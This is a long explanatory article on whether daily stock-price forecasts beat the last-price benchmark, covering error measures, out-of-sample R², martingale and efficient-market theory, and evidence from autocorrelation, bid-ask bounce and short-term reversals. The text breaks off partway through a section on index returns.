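# Do short-horizon stock price forecasts beat the last price, and what does a range hit rate show?

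## The last-price forecast and what it means to beat it

The last-price forecast predicts that a stock's next price will equal its latest one. If a share closed at $100 on Monday, the last-price forecast for Tuesday's close is $100. Forecasters also call it the naive, no-change, persistence or random-walk forecast. It takes no calculation, so it serves as a benchmark, and a more elaborate method shows skill only if its errors are smaller. Finance researchers have long asked whether statistical and machine-learning methods can beat it over a day or so, and the answer depends partly on how a study measures error and what it compares the error with.

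### Four days of prices

The table shows prices in dollars for an invented stock over four trading sessions. The open and close are the first and last prices of each session, and the high and low are the highest and lowest.

| Day | Open | High | Low | Close | Last-price forecast of the close | Forecast minus close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 99.70 | 100.60 | 99.20 | 100.00 | | |
| Tuesday | 100.20 | 101.40 | 99.60 | 101.00 | 100.00 | −1.00 |
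| Wednesday | 100.80 | 101.30 | 99.90 | 100.50 | 101.00 | +0.50 |
| Thursday | 101.20 | 102.80 | 100.90 | 102.50 | 100.50 | −2.00 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, regardless of sign, which here is (1.00 + 0.50 + 2.00) ÷ 3, or about $1.17. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss. The squares are 1.00, 0.25 and 4.00, their average is 1.75, and the RMSE is about $1.32. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the two measures can rank the same pair of forecasts differently. Thursday's $2.00 miss accounts for 57% of the total absolute error but 76% of the total squared error.

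The last price depends on the forecast origin, which Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) define in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* as the last known data point before forecasting begins. In the table, the origin is the previous close. If a forecaster instead waits for Thursday's first trade, at $101.20, the last-price forecast misses the close by $1.30 instead of $2.00. A model that uses the opening price should therefore be compared with a last-price forecast based on the opening price. If the model's stated origin is Wednesday's close, using Thursday's open is leakage, meaning the use of information nobody had when the forecast was supposedly made. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a one-day-ahead model uses summary statistics for the whole current day and so cannot run until midnight.

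The last-price forecast is a point forecast, meaning it gives a single number for the outcome. A prediction interval is a span, issued in advance, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Suppose a stock closes at $100 on Monday, and a forecaster expects daily changes to be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1. An 80% interval for Tuesday's close would run from about $98.72 to $101.28. Over many days, roughly 80% of closes should fall inside intervals built this way, and the share that actually does is called their coverage. The daily range, which on Tuesday was $99.60 to $101.40, records the prices at which the stock traded and is known only after the session ends. The range hit rate is the share of days on which a point forecast falls inside the daily range, so it does not measure coverage.

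### Prices and returns

A $1 error is 10% of the price of a $10 share but 0.2% of the price of a $500 share, so researchers usually work with returns. The return is the change in price divided by the earlier price. It was 1.00% on Tuesday, −0.50% on Wednesday and 1.99% on Thursday. Many studies instead use the log return, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old one. For moves this small, the two are nearly equal (Thursday's log return was 1.97%).

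A return is the change in price divided by the last price, so a forecast of no change in price is also a forecast of a zero return. If the last price is $100, a model that forecasts a close of $100.30 on Tuesday has forecast a return of 0.30%, and that return is all it adds to what was already known. The error in dollars is the last price multiplied by the error in the return, so switching from one scale to the other cannot help a model much, though dollar errors give somewhat more weight to days when the price is high.

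### Random walks and martingales

Under some conditions, no method can do better than the last price. The simplest case is a random walk without drift, in which each new price is the old price plus a random change that averages zero and is independent of everything before it. Hewamalage and colleagues write that the last-price forecast is the best in theory for such a series. If a more complex method shows a smaller error, it has been lucky, and its advantage should disappear in a large enough dataset.

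Price changes do not have to be independent for the last price to be the best forecast. It is enough that prices follow a martingale, a series whose next change has an expected value of zero, given its past. *A Nonrandom Walk Down Wall Street* (Lo, 1997) derives from this property that today's price is the forecast of tomorrow's with the smallest average squared error. This is because the expected squared error of any forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome's expected value. The forecaster cannot control the variance, and the gap is zero only when the forecast equals the expected value, which for a martingale is the last price.

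The size of a martingale's moves can still be predictable. A stock might move by 50 cents on calm days and $3 on turbulent ones, with turbulent days coming in runs and a fair coin deciding the direction each time. After a turbulent day a large move is likely, so the changes are not independent. A forecaster can use this to widen tomorrow's prediction interval, but not to improve the point forecast, because the large move is as likely to be down as up. Evidence that volatility is predictable is therefore not evidence against the last-price forecast.

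Terminology in this area is loose. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow A Random Walk*, call the random walk a special case of a martingale, which is true of a walk without drift. Lo separates three strengths of the random-walk hypothesis. The strictest requires returns to be independent and drawn from one fixed distribution. A weaker version keeps the independence but lets the distribution change. The weakest requires only that returns be uncorrelated, which rules out linear methods such as regression but not nonlinear ones. Changing volatility alone may lead a test to reject the strictest version.

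A zero expected change does not make a price as likely to rise as to fall, though Lo also remarks that it does. Suppose a stock gains 10 cents with probability 0.9 and loses 90 cents with probability 0.1. Its expected change is zero, yet someone who predicts a rise every day is right nine times in ten. A zero expected change makes the last price the best forecast for squared error, but not necessarily for absolute error. For this stock, forecasting "up 10 cents" every day gives an MAE of 10 cents, against 18 for the last-price forecast, because the median outcome, not the mean, minimises absolute error. The last-price forecast has the lower RMSE, at 30 cents against about 32. Real daily returns are far less lopsided, but a small advantage on MAE or direction may still come from the shape of the distribution rather than from any knowledge of where the price is going.

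### Adding an average return

Stocks have tended to rise over the long run, and Lo points out that a positive expected change may be the reward investors require for bearing risk. A random walk with drift allows for this by adding a constant average change to each step, so its forecast is the last price plus that average change.

Adding the average return to the last price barely improves the forecast in this example. If the average daily return is 0.04%, roughly 10% a year, and the standard deviation is 1%, the expected squared error of the zero-return forecast is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 1 + 0.0016 squared percentage points. A forecaster who knew the average exactly would remove the second term, which would cut the squared error by about 0.16% and the RMSE by about 0.08%.

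The average isn't known exactly, so it has to be estimated. If returns are uncorrelated, an estimate from T past days has a sampling variance of 1/T in the same units, which adds to the forecast error. The estimated average improves on a forecast of zero only when 1/T is less than 0.0016, which requires more than 625 trading days, or about two and a half years. For a single stock with the same average return and a standard deviation of 2%, it takes more than 2,500 days, or about ten years, and the true average would have to stay constant throughout. A forecaster who is right that stocks drift upward can therefore still do worse than the last price by adding an estimate of that drift.

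### Out-of-sample R²

Comparisons of squared error usually appear as an out-of-sample R², where "out-of-sample" means that the researcher computes it on data that played no part in fitting the model. With the last price as the benchmark, the definition is

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the last-price forecast's squared errors).

When the fraction is written in returns, its denominator is the sum of squared returns, because the benchmark forecasts a return of zero each day. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R^2 and Directional Accuracy*, uses this form for daily returns on two American stock indices, with a random walk without drift as the baseline. A positive value means the model had less squared error than the last price, zero means a tie, and a negative value means it had more. Studies that report a ratio of RMSEs give the same information,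 because R² is one minus the square of that ratio.

A rule that adds 50 cents to the last price every day forecasts $100.50, $101.50 and $101.00 for the invented stock. It misses by $0.50, $1.00 and $1.50, so its squared errors sum to 3.50, against 5.25 for the last price, and its R² is 33%. The rule involves no insight. The stock happened to rise on two of the three days, and an R² of that size is easy to get by accident with so few observations.

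*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) also reports an out-of-sample R², but with a different benchmark. It compares forecasts of monthly and annual S&P 500 returns with the historical average return up to the previous period. A positive value means that the model beat that average, but not necessarily that it beat a forecast of zero. Using the figures above, an average estimated from 250 days has an expected squared error of 1.0040, while the zero-return forecast has 1.0016. Repeating the last price, with no model, would therefore give an R² of about 0.24% against the average.

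The choice between the historical average return and zero return (the last price) as a benchmark matters less when the history is long. Campbell and Thompson estimated their average from index returns going back to 1871. For an index with a stable mean and that much data, the average is a reasonable benchmark, possibly harder to beat than zero. For a single stock with a few years of prices, the average is likely to be the weaker benchmark, so a forecast that beats it also needs to be compared with the last price.

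### How the last price became the benchmark

The idea that prices move by chance is much older than these measures. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier developed a theory of it in his 1900 doctoral thesis, *The Theory of Speculation*. In the first part of *The Analysis of Economic Time-Series* (1953), the British statistician Maurice Kendall argued from price records that the movements looked random. Eugene Fama's *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices* (1965), a less technical version of his doctoral thesis, brought the argument to more readers.

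The habit of comparing every forecasting model with the last price owes more to a study of currencies than to these works on the behaviour of prices. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested the leading economic models of exchange rates and several purely statistical ones on the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket. They re-estimated each model every month using only the data available by then, and forecast one to twelve months ahead from November 1976 to June 1981. They even gave the economic models the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, which no real forecaster would have had. In their main comparison, no model had a lower RMSE than the random walk at any horizon.

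With a different proxy for expected inflation, two of the economic models beat the random walk for the mark at one month, by 0.02 and 0.05 percentage points. A random walk with drift beat the plain one by about half a point for the pound at six and twelve months, but it was slightly worse at one month and much worse for the yen. Meese and Rogoff argued that an approximately correct restriction, such as "no change", can forecast better than a richer model whose coefficients are estimated from a limited sample, which is also the problem with the estimated average return. They did not conclude that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly, or that the random walk forecasts well. Its typical miss for the yen was 3.7% at one month and 18.3% at twelve.

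*Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024) collected 8,413 forecast errors from four decades of exchange-rate research, and every paper in its collection used the random walk for comparison. The RMSE of the competing models averaged 1.042 times that of the random walk, which corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of about −9%. Results varied widely, and some kinds of model, notably linear ones built on the relative price levels of two countries, did tend to beat the benchmark. Most of this evidence is monthly or quarterly, so it explains where the standard came from but is of little use for judging forecasts of tomorrow's share price.

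Machine-learning researchers have been slower to adopt the standard. Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) observe in *Mind the naive forecast!* that studies of new methods on volatile economic and financial series mostly compare complex models with one another and omit the simple baselines that are routine in other fields. A model can rank first in such a comparison and still have larger errors than the last price.

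## Why little predictability should remain, and how small a gain would matter

Trading on forecasts should make the last price hard to beat. If many traders could tell that a share would close higher tomorrow, they would buy it today and push up its price until little of the expected rise was left.

### Samuelson's proof

The economist Paul Samuelson turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015). The theorem concerns futures contracts, which fix a price now for a commodity delivered later. Delcey sets out the steps in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. On the day a contract expires, its price must equal the spot price (the price for immediate delivery), because traders could otherwise profit from the gap without risk. Before that day, nobody knows what the spot price will be. Samuelson assumed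 that traders know the probability of each possible price, and that competition sets the futures price at the expected spot price, given their information.

The rest follows from a rule of probability. If P is the spot price at expiry and Iₜ is the information traders have on day t, the futures price that day is

Yₜ = E[P | Iₜ].

Tomorrow's futures price will be the expected value of P given tomorrow's information. As long as traders forget nothing, the average of tomorrow's expectation, taken over everything they might learn in between, is today's expectation. Therefore

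E[Yₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[P | Iₜ] = Yₜ,

which makes the futures price a martingale.

Suppose wheat will sell on Wednesday for either $110 or $90 a tonne, with equal probability. Monday's futures price is then $100. A weather report on Tuesday will either raise the chance of the high price to 80% or cut it to 20%, with equal probability. The futures price will move to $106 or $94, so it is certain to change, but its expected change is zero. The spot price can still be predictable. If everyone expects wheat to be cheaper after the harvest, contracts for delivery then already cost less.

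The futures price in this example cannot leave the range from $90 to $110, whereas a random walk would sooner or later pass any limit. Samuelson had been describing a martingale. In *Samuelson Interview* (2018), a conversation with the economist Robert Merton, he says he never believed in a true random walk, under which a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

In 1973 Samuelson extended the result to shares, replacing the spot price with the discounted value of future dividends. Investors who discount the future expect a positive return, so the expected price change is not exactly zero, but it is small over one day. According to *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (1980), competitive prices need not be martingales, but they should come close over short periods even when traders are risk-averse.

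The assumption that traders know the right probabilities matters more. If they regularly underreacted to earnings announcements, the price would drift for some days after each one, and a forecaster could use the drift. The theorem rules out such mistakes by assumption, so it cannot show that they are absent. Samuelson warned, in a passage Delcey quotes, that the theorem does not prove "that actual competitive markets work well".

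### Efficient markets

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) gave the idea its best-known form, that a market is efficient if prices "fully reflect" available information. That definition could not be tested as worded, so Fama restated it in terms of expected returns. The expected return investors require from a stock depends on its risk. In an efficient market, the actual return differs from the required return by an amount that averages zero, given the available information. A trading rule that uses only that information therefore cannot be expected to earn more than the required return.

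Fama sorted tests by the information they cover. Weak-form tests use past prices, semi-strong tests add other public information, and strong-form tests check whether anyone profits from private information. A forecast based on a price chart tests only the weak form.

The last price may not be the best forecast, even in an efficient market. If the return investors require rises on some days and falls on others, a forecaster who can track it will beat the last price even when the market has made no mistake. Fama thought that for stocks, over a day or even a month, such changes were trivial compared with the other causes of price movement. If he was right, tracking them would improve only slightly on the last price.

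Fama did not expect the efficient market hypothesis to be literally true, and called it "an extreme null hypothesis". Prices would certainly reflect all information if trading cost nothing, information were free and everyone agreed on what it meant. No real market meets these conditions, but he argued that a market could be efficient without them.

### Why some predictability should survive

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that, because research costs money, prices cannot permanently reflect all of its findings or none of them. If prices already reflected everything research could uncover, traders could not earn back what they spent on it and would stop paying for it. Prices would then reflect no research, and the first trader to resume paying for it would profit.

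In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, a risky asset's payoff has one part that traders can learn by paying a fee and another that nobody can learn. Traders who do not pay try to infer the learnable part from the price, but they succeed only partly because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more traders pay, the others can infer more from the price, and the advantage of paying shrinks until it just covers the fee. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

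Their equilibrium condition implies that a trader who pays for research has a squared forecast error smaller by the share 1 − e^(−2ac) than a forecast based on the price alone, where c is the research fee and a is the trader's aversion to risk. For a small fee, this share is roughly 2ac, or twice the trader's relative risk aversion (a multiplied by wealth) times the fee as a share of wealth. If relative risk aversion is 3, research costs 1% of wealth a year, and each of 252 trading days is treated as a separate round of the model, the daily R² is about 2 × 3 × 0.01 ÷ 252, or 0.024%. This rough illustration suggests that research can pay for itself with a very small forecasting advantage.

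The argument applies to information that is costly to obtain. It gives much less reason to expect a reward for running a standard method on past daily prices, which anyone can download. However, a method that is expensive to develop might itself count as costly information.

A price pattern may disappear once traders discover it. Suppose a stock has tended to rise 0.5% on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy on Thursday and sell on Friday, raising Thursday's close and lowering Friday's, until the gain no longer covers their costs. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that stable patterns "will self-destruct when discovered by a large number of investors". If traders discovered the Friday pattern two years ago, a model fitted to ten years of prices will still forecast it, and a test over the whole decade will overstate how well the model can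 forecast now.

### What a small R² does to the error

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, give the highest R² any forecast can reach as the variance of the expected return, given past information, divided by the total variance of returns. They note that studies forecasting returns across many stocks typically report an out-of-sample R² below 1%. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, a forecast with an R² of 1% carries less than a hundredth of the information in a fair coin toss.

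Because R² compares squared errors, a model's RMSE equals that of the last-price forecast multiplied by √(1 − R²). If R² is 1%, the factor is 0.995, so RMSE is 0.5% lower. For a $100 stock whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, RMSE falls by less than one cent, from $1.50 to about $1.4925.

With an R² of 1%, the best forecast's predicted changes have a standard deviation equal to √0.01, or one tenth, of that of the stock's actual changes. The forecast would typically differ from the last price by about 15 cents but would reduce the RMSE by only three quarters of a cent. An improvement that small would not be visible on a chart of forecast and actual prices.

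### What a small R² is worth to an investor

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Campbell and Thompson estimate an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.374 for the American stock market, using monthly data since 1871. They also show that an investor should compare an R² with the squared Sharpe ratio over the same period, not with 100%.

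In their model, the next excess return is a fixed average, plus a predictable part x, plus a random shock e. Setting the average to zero leaves only the profit from timing. An investor who weighs average return against variance then holds an amount of the stock proportional to x, selling it short (borrowing shares to sell, so as to gain from a fall) when x is negative. The scale of the position does not affect the Sharpe ratio, so the daily profit can be written as

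x(x + e) = x² + xe.

The average profit is the variance of x. If x and e are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the profit is Var(x)Var(e) + 2Var(x)². The daily Sharpe ratio is the average profit divided by the square root of this variance. Since R² = Var(x) ÷ [Var(x) + Var(e)], the ratio equals √[R² ÷ (1 + R²)], which is almost exactly √R² when R² is small.

A daily R² of 0.4% therefore gives a daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.063. If profits are uncorrelated from day to day, the average profit over a year of 252 trading days is 252 times the daily average, and the standard deviation is √252, or about 15.9, times the daily one. The yearly Sharpe ratio is therefore about 1.0 before costs, well over twice the figure for holding the market. The same forecast lowers the RMSE on the $100 stock by about 0.3 cents.

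Fama judged a signal of nearly this size differently. He called a correlation of 0.06 between one day's price change and the next, which corresponds to an R² of 0.36%, "probably insignificant from an economic viewpoint". Trading costs explain much of the difference. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, trading on the signal would earn about 7 cents a day on each $100 held, before costs. A position based on the previous day's change would reverse about every second day, and even exchange members at the time paid fees of about 10 cents per $100 for a purchase and sale. Those fees would come to about 5 cents a day, and other investors also paid commissions.

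A high R² should arouse suspicion, because a regression that achieved one would be, in Campbell and Thompson's words, "too profitable to believe". The same R² is even harder to believe when a method is supposed to achieve it on many stocks. If a method had a daily R² of 0.4% on each of 25 stocks with independent returns, the yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 5. Real stocks tend to move together, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

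The value of a given R² also depends on the length of the forecast period. One of Campbell and Thompson's best-known predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43% in one version. They calculate that an investor could have used it to raise the average portfolio return by about 36%, partly by taking more risk. A daily forecaster makes about 21 forecasts a month, so a daily R² of only 0.02% would give about the same yearly Sharpe ratio from timing.

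For an asset that also has a positive average return, timing raises the squared Sharpe ratio by approximately R². In *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008) made monthly forecasts with an R² of nearly 1.6% against the historical average, and they report a 77% higher Sharpe ratio for an investor who used those forecasts. Starting from Campbell and Thompson's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, the approximation predicts a rise of about 54%. The two studies cover different samples, so an exact match would be surprising, but both increases are large for such a small R².

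### How many days it takes to detect a signal

Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error, a t-statistic of 2, before they treat an effect as real. The standard error of a correlation measured over n days is about 1/√n, and the correlation between a well-scaled forecast and the return is √R². The expected t-statistic is therefore about √(nR²), which reaches 2 when n = 4/R².

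| Daily R² | Reduction in RMSE | Reduction on a $100 stock, in cents | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs | Days for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 1.6 | 400 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 80 |

If a forecast explains 0.4% of the variance in daily returns, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 1,000 trading days, or about four years. At 0.1%, that takes 4,000 days, or almost sixteen years. A real signal would still fall short of 2 about half the time, because results scatter around the expected value. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as many days. Fama adds that large price changes are more common than a normal distribution implies, so the usual standard error is too small and even more days are needed.

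Waiting for more data helps only if the pattern lasts. If other traders remove it after two years, a forecaster has about 500 trading days to find it, and the pattern needs an R² of about 0.8% to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in that time. Weaker patterns could disappear before anyone could establish that they existed.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster already knows the best way to turn the available information into a forecast. In practice, the forecaster must estimate a model's coefficients from past returns. Estimating each coefficient from n days of data adds about 1/n of the return variance to the expected squared error, as estimating the average return did. For an ordinary regression with k coefficients, the out-of-sample R² is therefore roughly the true R² minus k/n. With five coefficients fitted on 1,000 days, k/n is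 0.5%, which cancels a true R² of 0.5%.

If the true R² is 0.4%, a regression with 20 coefficients needs 5,000 trading days of data, or about twenty years, to forecast as accurately as the last price. Campbell and Thompson point out that the expected out-of-sample R² is negative when returns are unpredictable, so a result of zero may be weak evidence of some predictability.

A forecaster can recover part of the loss by shrinking the forecasts towards the last price. In the example with five coefficients, halving every forecast return raises the expected out-of-sample R² from zero to 0.25%, because it keeps half of each predicted move but cuts the variance from estimation errors to a quarter. Many machine-learning methods shrink their coefficients for the same reason, so a loss estimated from the number of parameters can be too high. Choosing how much to shrink also takes data, though.

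Restrictions from economic theory can also improve forecasts. Campbell and Thompson forecast monthly market returns from several valuation ratios. When they estimated the coefficients freely, the out-of-sample R² values ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. When they fixed the coefficients at values from a simple theory of share valuation, the range was 0.24% to 0.97%.

Theory cannot prove that daily predictability is exactly zero, and the arguments about costly information give a reason to expect a little. Theory does indicate its rough size. An R² of a few tenths of a percent is already valuable, and one of several percent is hard to believe without first checking for leakage or other mistakes. A test that finds no predictability does not prove it is zero either, because over 1,000 days a true R² of 0.1% gives an expected t-statistic of only 1, even if the forecaster knows every coefficient in advance.

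## What past daily returns show about predictability

A stock's past returns are the easiest information for a forecaster to get. Researchers mainly use two statistics, the autocorrelation and the variance ratio, to test whether these returns help predict later ones.

### Autocorrelation

The first-order autocorrelation, ρ₁, is the correlation between each day's return and the previous day's. A positive value means rises tend to follow rises, and a negative value means prices tend to reverse. The second-order autocorrelation, ρ₂, compares returns two days apart, and so on.

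The first-order autocorrelation, ρ₁, is also the slope of the best straight-line forecast of the next day's return from today's. If ρ₁ is −0.10 and a stock's return today is 2 percentage points above its average, the forecast for the next day is 0.2 percentage points below average. The R² of this forecast is ρ₁ squared, which is 1% in this example.

### The variance ratio

The variance ratio, VR(q), combines several autocorrelations in one number. It is the variance of q-day returns divided by q times the variance of one-day returns. When returns are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so a five-day return has five times the variance of a one-day return. The ratio therefore equals 1 for a random walk. It exceeds 1 if returns tend to continue in the same direction and falls below 1 if they tend to reverse.

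For two days, the variance of the combined return is σ² + σ² + 2ρ₁σ², where σ² is the one-day variance. Dividing by 2σ² gives VR(2) = 1 + ρ₁. Over q days there are q − k pairs of days that lie k days apart, and each pair adds 2ρₖσ² to the variance. Dividing the total by qσ² gives

VR(q) = 1 + 2Σ(1 − k/q)ρₖ,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to q − 1.

The variance ratio can detect weak autocorrelation that is spread over several days. If each of the first four autocorrelations is 0.025, then VR(5) = 1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) × 0.025 = 1.10. With 2,500 days of data, each autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.02, so none of the four would look unusual alone. The standard error of VR(5) is about 0.044, so 1.10 is about 2.3 standard errors above 1.

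The variance ratio can also miss stronger predictability. If the autocorrelations are ρ₁ = 0.05 at one day and ρ₂ = −0.10 at two days, their weighted contributions cancel and the three-day ratio, VR(3), is exactly 1. Yet a forecast using the previous two days' returns would have an R² of about 1.3%.

Lo and MacKinlay designed their version of the test to allow for changing volatility, which could otherwise be mistaken for predictability. Portnaya (2026), in *The Bounce Has No Direction*, checked this with simulated returns that were uncorrelated but had calm and turbulent periods. A version that assumed constant volatility wrongly rejected the random walk in 10–12% of cases instead of the intended 5%, while the adjusted version wrongly rejected it in about 5%.

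### Weekly returns, 1962–1985

Lo and MacKinlay applied the test to 1,216 weeks of American stock returns. For an index that gave every company equal weight, VR(2) was 1.30, which implies a weekly autocorrelation of about 0.30 and an R² of about 9%. The autocorrelation was 0.42 for a portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth. The evidence against a random walk was weaker for an index that weighted companies by market value and came mainly from the first half of the period. With four-week returns, the test generally did not reject the random walk for either index.

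For single stocks, by contrast, the average autocorrelation was −0.03 among 625 companies with complete records. Lo and MacKinlay judged this statistically and economically insignificant.

An index can be much more predictable than its members because averaging removes most company-specific noise. Suppose a market-wide component with an autocorrelation of 0.30 accounts for a tenth of each stock's variance, and the rest is unpredictable. Each stock then has an autocorrelation of 0.03 and an R² of 0.09%, while a broad index of such stocks has an R² of nearly 9%. Someone forecasting a single stock would gain almost nothing from this pattern.

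### Stale prices in indexes

Some of the predictability in an index comes from how its publisher calculates it. The calculation uses each stock's latest price, which may be hours or days old if the stock trades rarely. If good news arrives late on Monday, the busiest stocks rise at once, but a stock that does not trade again until Tuesday adds its rise to Tuesday's index. A gain in the index one day therefore tends to precede a gain the next day, even if every trade takes place at a fair price.

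Lo and MacKinlay modelled stale prices by giving each stock the same probability of not trading on any day. In their model, the daily autocorrelation of a large index equals that probability. If 10% of stocks do not trade each day, the daily autocorrelation is 0.10, but the weekly figure is 0.021 because most delays end within the week. Even if half the stocks did not trade each day, the weekly autocorrelation would be 0.17, so stale prices alone could not explain the 0.30 they had measured. Some companies' slow reactions to market news may account for part of the rest.

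Stale prices matter more in daily data. A daily autocorrelation of 0.10 in index returns gives an R² of 1%, which is enough to beat the last-price forecast for the index. A trader could not earn the predicted gain, because nobody has to sell the inactive stocks at their old prices.

### Daily returns of American stocks, 1960–2019

Lewellen (2022), in *Autocorrelation of stock and bond returns, 1960–2019*, used daily returns on all American common stocks in a standard research database, which averaged between about 2,900 and 6,300 companies a day, depending on the period. For each day, Lewellen regressed that day's returns on the previous day's returns across all the stocks, then averaged the daily slopes. Because each day has its own regression, a rise or fall common to all stocks doesn't affect the slope. A negative slope means that stocks that did better than others yesterday tend to do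 worse than others today.

The average slope was −0.089 over the 60 years. It was −0.064 in 1960–1979, −0.136 in 1980–1999 and −0.067 in 2000–2019. Squaring the slope gives an approximate R² if the spread of returns across stocks is about the same on both days.

| Stocks and period | Average slope | Approximate R² | Expected relative return after a 3% relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks, 1960–2019 | −0.089 | 0.79% | −0.27% |
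| All stocks, 2000–2019 | −0.067 | 0.45% | −0.20% |
| Least actively traded group, 2000–2019 | −0.131 | 1.7% | −0.39% |
| All stocks, 2000–2019, midpoint of bid and ask | −0.012 | 0.014% | −0.04% |
| Large companies, 2000–2019 | −0.004 | 0.0016% | −0.01% |

These R² values describe differences between stocks on the same day, not the movements of one stock over time. They also give every company equal weight, regardless of size. The 0.45% figure, which looks valuable by the previous section's standards, falls to about a thirtieth of its size when Lewellen replaces the closing trade with the midpoint of the bid and ask quotes.

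A pattern can be useless for forecasting one company's next close even when the evidence for it across the market is very strong. The midpoint slope of −0.012 has a t-statistic of −9.4 because Lewellen had data on nearly 4,700 stocks a day for 20 years. For a single stock with an R² of 0.014%, it would take about 28,000 trading days, or 110 years, for the expected t-statistic to reach 2 in magnitude.

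Reversals continue beyond the first day. With returns measured at midpoints, the slopes for the next ten days add up to −0.050, so about 5% of a relative gain disappears within two weeks. Using all ten days would help a forecaster only slightly, because the squares of the ten slopes add up to about 0.04%.

### Bid-ask bounce

A dealer buys shares at the bid and sells them at the ask, which is higher. Suppose a stock is worth $100, with a bid of $99.50 and an ask of $100.50. If the day's last trade is a customer's purchase, the stock closes at $100.50. The next day's last trade is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, so the expected close is $100 if the stock's value does not change. The last price is therefore 50 cents too high as a forecast, and the midpoint of the quotes, $100, is a better one.

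A model that had learned this would beat the last-price forecast, but traders could not profit from its forecasts. To bet on the expected fall, a trader would have to sell at $99.50 and buy back at $100.50.

Roll's formula, which the economist Richard Roll published in 1984, gives the size of the effect. If d is the spread between bid and ask as a share of the price, each close lies d/2 above or below the midpoint. This deviation has a variance of d²/4. It enters one day's return with a plus sign and the next day's with a minus sign, so

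ρ₁ = −d² ÷ (4 × variance of returns).

With a spread of 1% and a daily standard deviation of 4%, the autocorrelation is −0.016. Lewellen reports that the average spread actually paid, weighting companies by market value, is 0.16%. With that spread and a daily standard deviation of 2%, the autocorrelation is only −0.0016.

In 2000–2019, bid-ask bounce accounted for most of the first day's reversal, since the slope shrank from −0.067 to −0.012 when returns were measured from bid-ask midpoints. With the average spread of about 1%, the formula predicts a smaller change. One likely reason is that the formula squares the spread, so the stocks with the widest spreads have a disproportionate effect.

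Spreads were wider in earlier decades, but bid-ask bounce is unlikely to explain all the reversals then either. Lewellen calculates that spreads would have needed to average 3% to produce the ten-day reversal for 1960–2019. And under Roll's formula, bounce causes no reversal after the first day.

### Payment for supplying liquidity

Prices can also reverse because investors pay to trade quickly. When a fund has to sell a large holding, the traders who buy it risk a loss until they resell the shares, so they buy only at a discount. The discount is their payment for supplying liquidity, the ability to trade without delay. The price recovers once the selling stops.

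In *Reversals and the returns to liquidity provision* (2023), Dai, Medhat and colleagues tested this explanation on American stocks from 1973 to 2021. Buying the previous month's worst performers and selling the best performers earned an average of 0.31% a month before trading costs, with a t-statistic of 1.68. When they measured each stock against its industry and ignored price changes around earnings announcements, the average return rose to 1.08% a month, with a t-statistic of 9.35.

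Stock prices tend to keep moving in the same direction after earnings news, and so do whole industries after recent moves. A 4% fall caused by a hurried seller is more likely to reverse than a 4% fall caused by poor earnings, but the two look identical in a price series, so a forecaster who uses only past prices has to average over both.

Dai and colleagues also found that reversals are quicker and initially larger in volatile stocks, which are riskier to hold. Reversals end within two weeks in heavily traded stocks but last almost three months in thinly traded ones. These patterns fit the liquidity explanation. Lewellen is less convinced that liquidity explains everything. From 1960 to 1999, large companies' relative gains tended to continue for one day and then reverse, which is hard to explain with either bounce or a simple payment for liquidity.

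Dai and colleagues describe simple reversals as fairly weak outside the smallest companies, and much weaker since American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001. *Short Term Reversals and the Efficiency of Liquidity Provision* attributes the decline to stronger competition among market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell.

Machine-learning models may learn the same pattern. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) used a neural network to choose ten S&P 500 stocks to buy and ten to sell short. The network bought recent losers and sold stocks that had risen far more than the average stock in the previous five days. A good result from such a network may therefore come more from short-term reversal than from any complex pattern, so a simple rule that buys recent losers is a useful comparison.

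### Index returns changed sign

Indexes showed positive autocorrelation for decades, as they had in Lo and MacKinlay's data. *Indexing and stock market serial dependence around the world* (Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da, 2018) covers 20 indexes in 15 countries through 2016, with some series starting in 1951. It splits the data at March 1999, where an earlier international study had ended.

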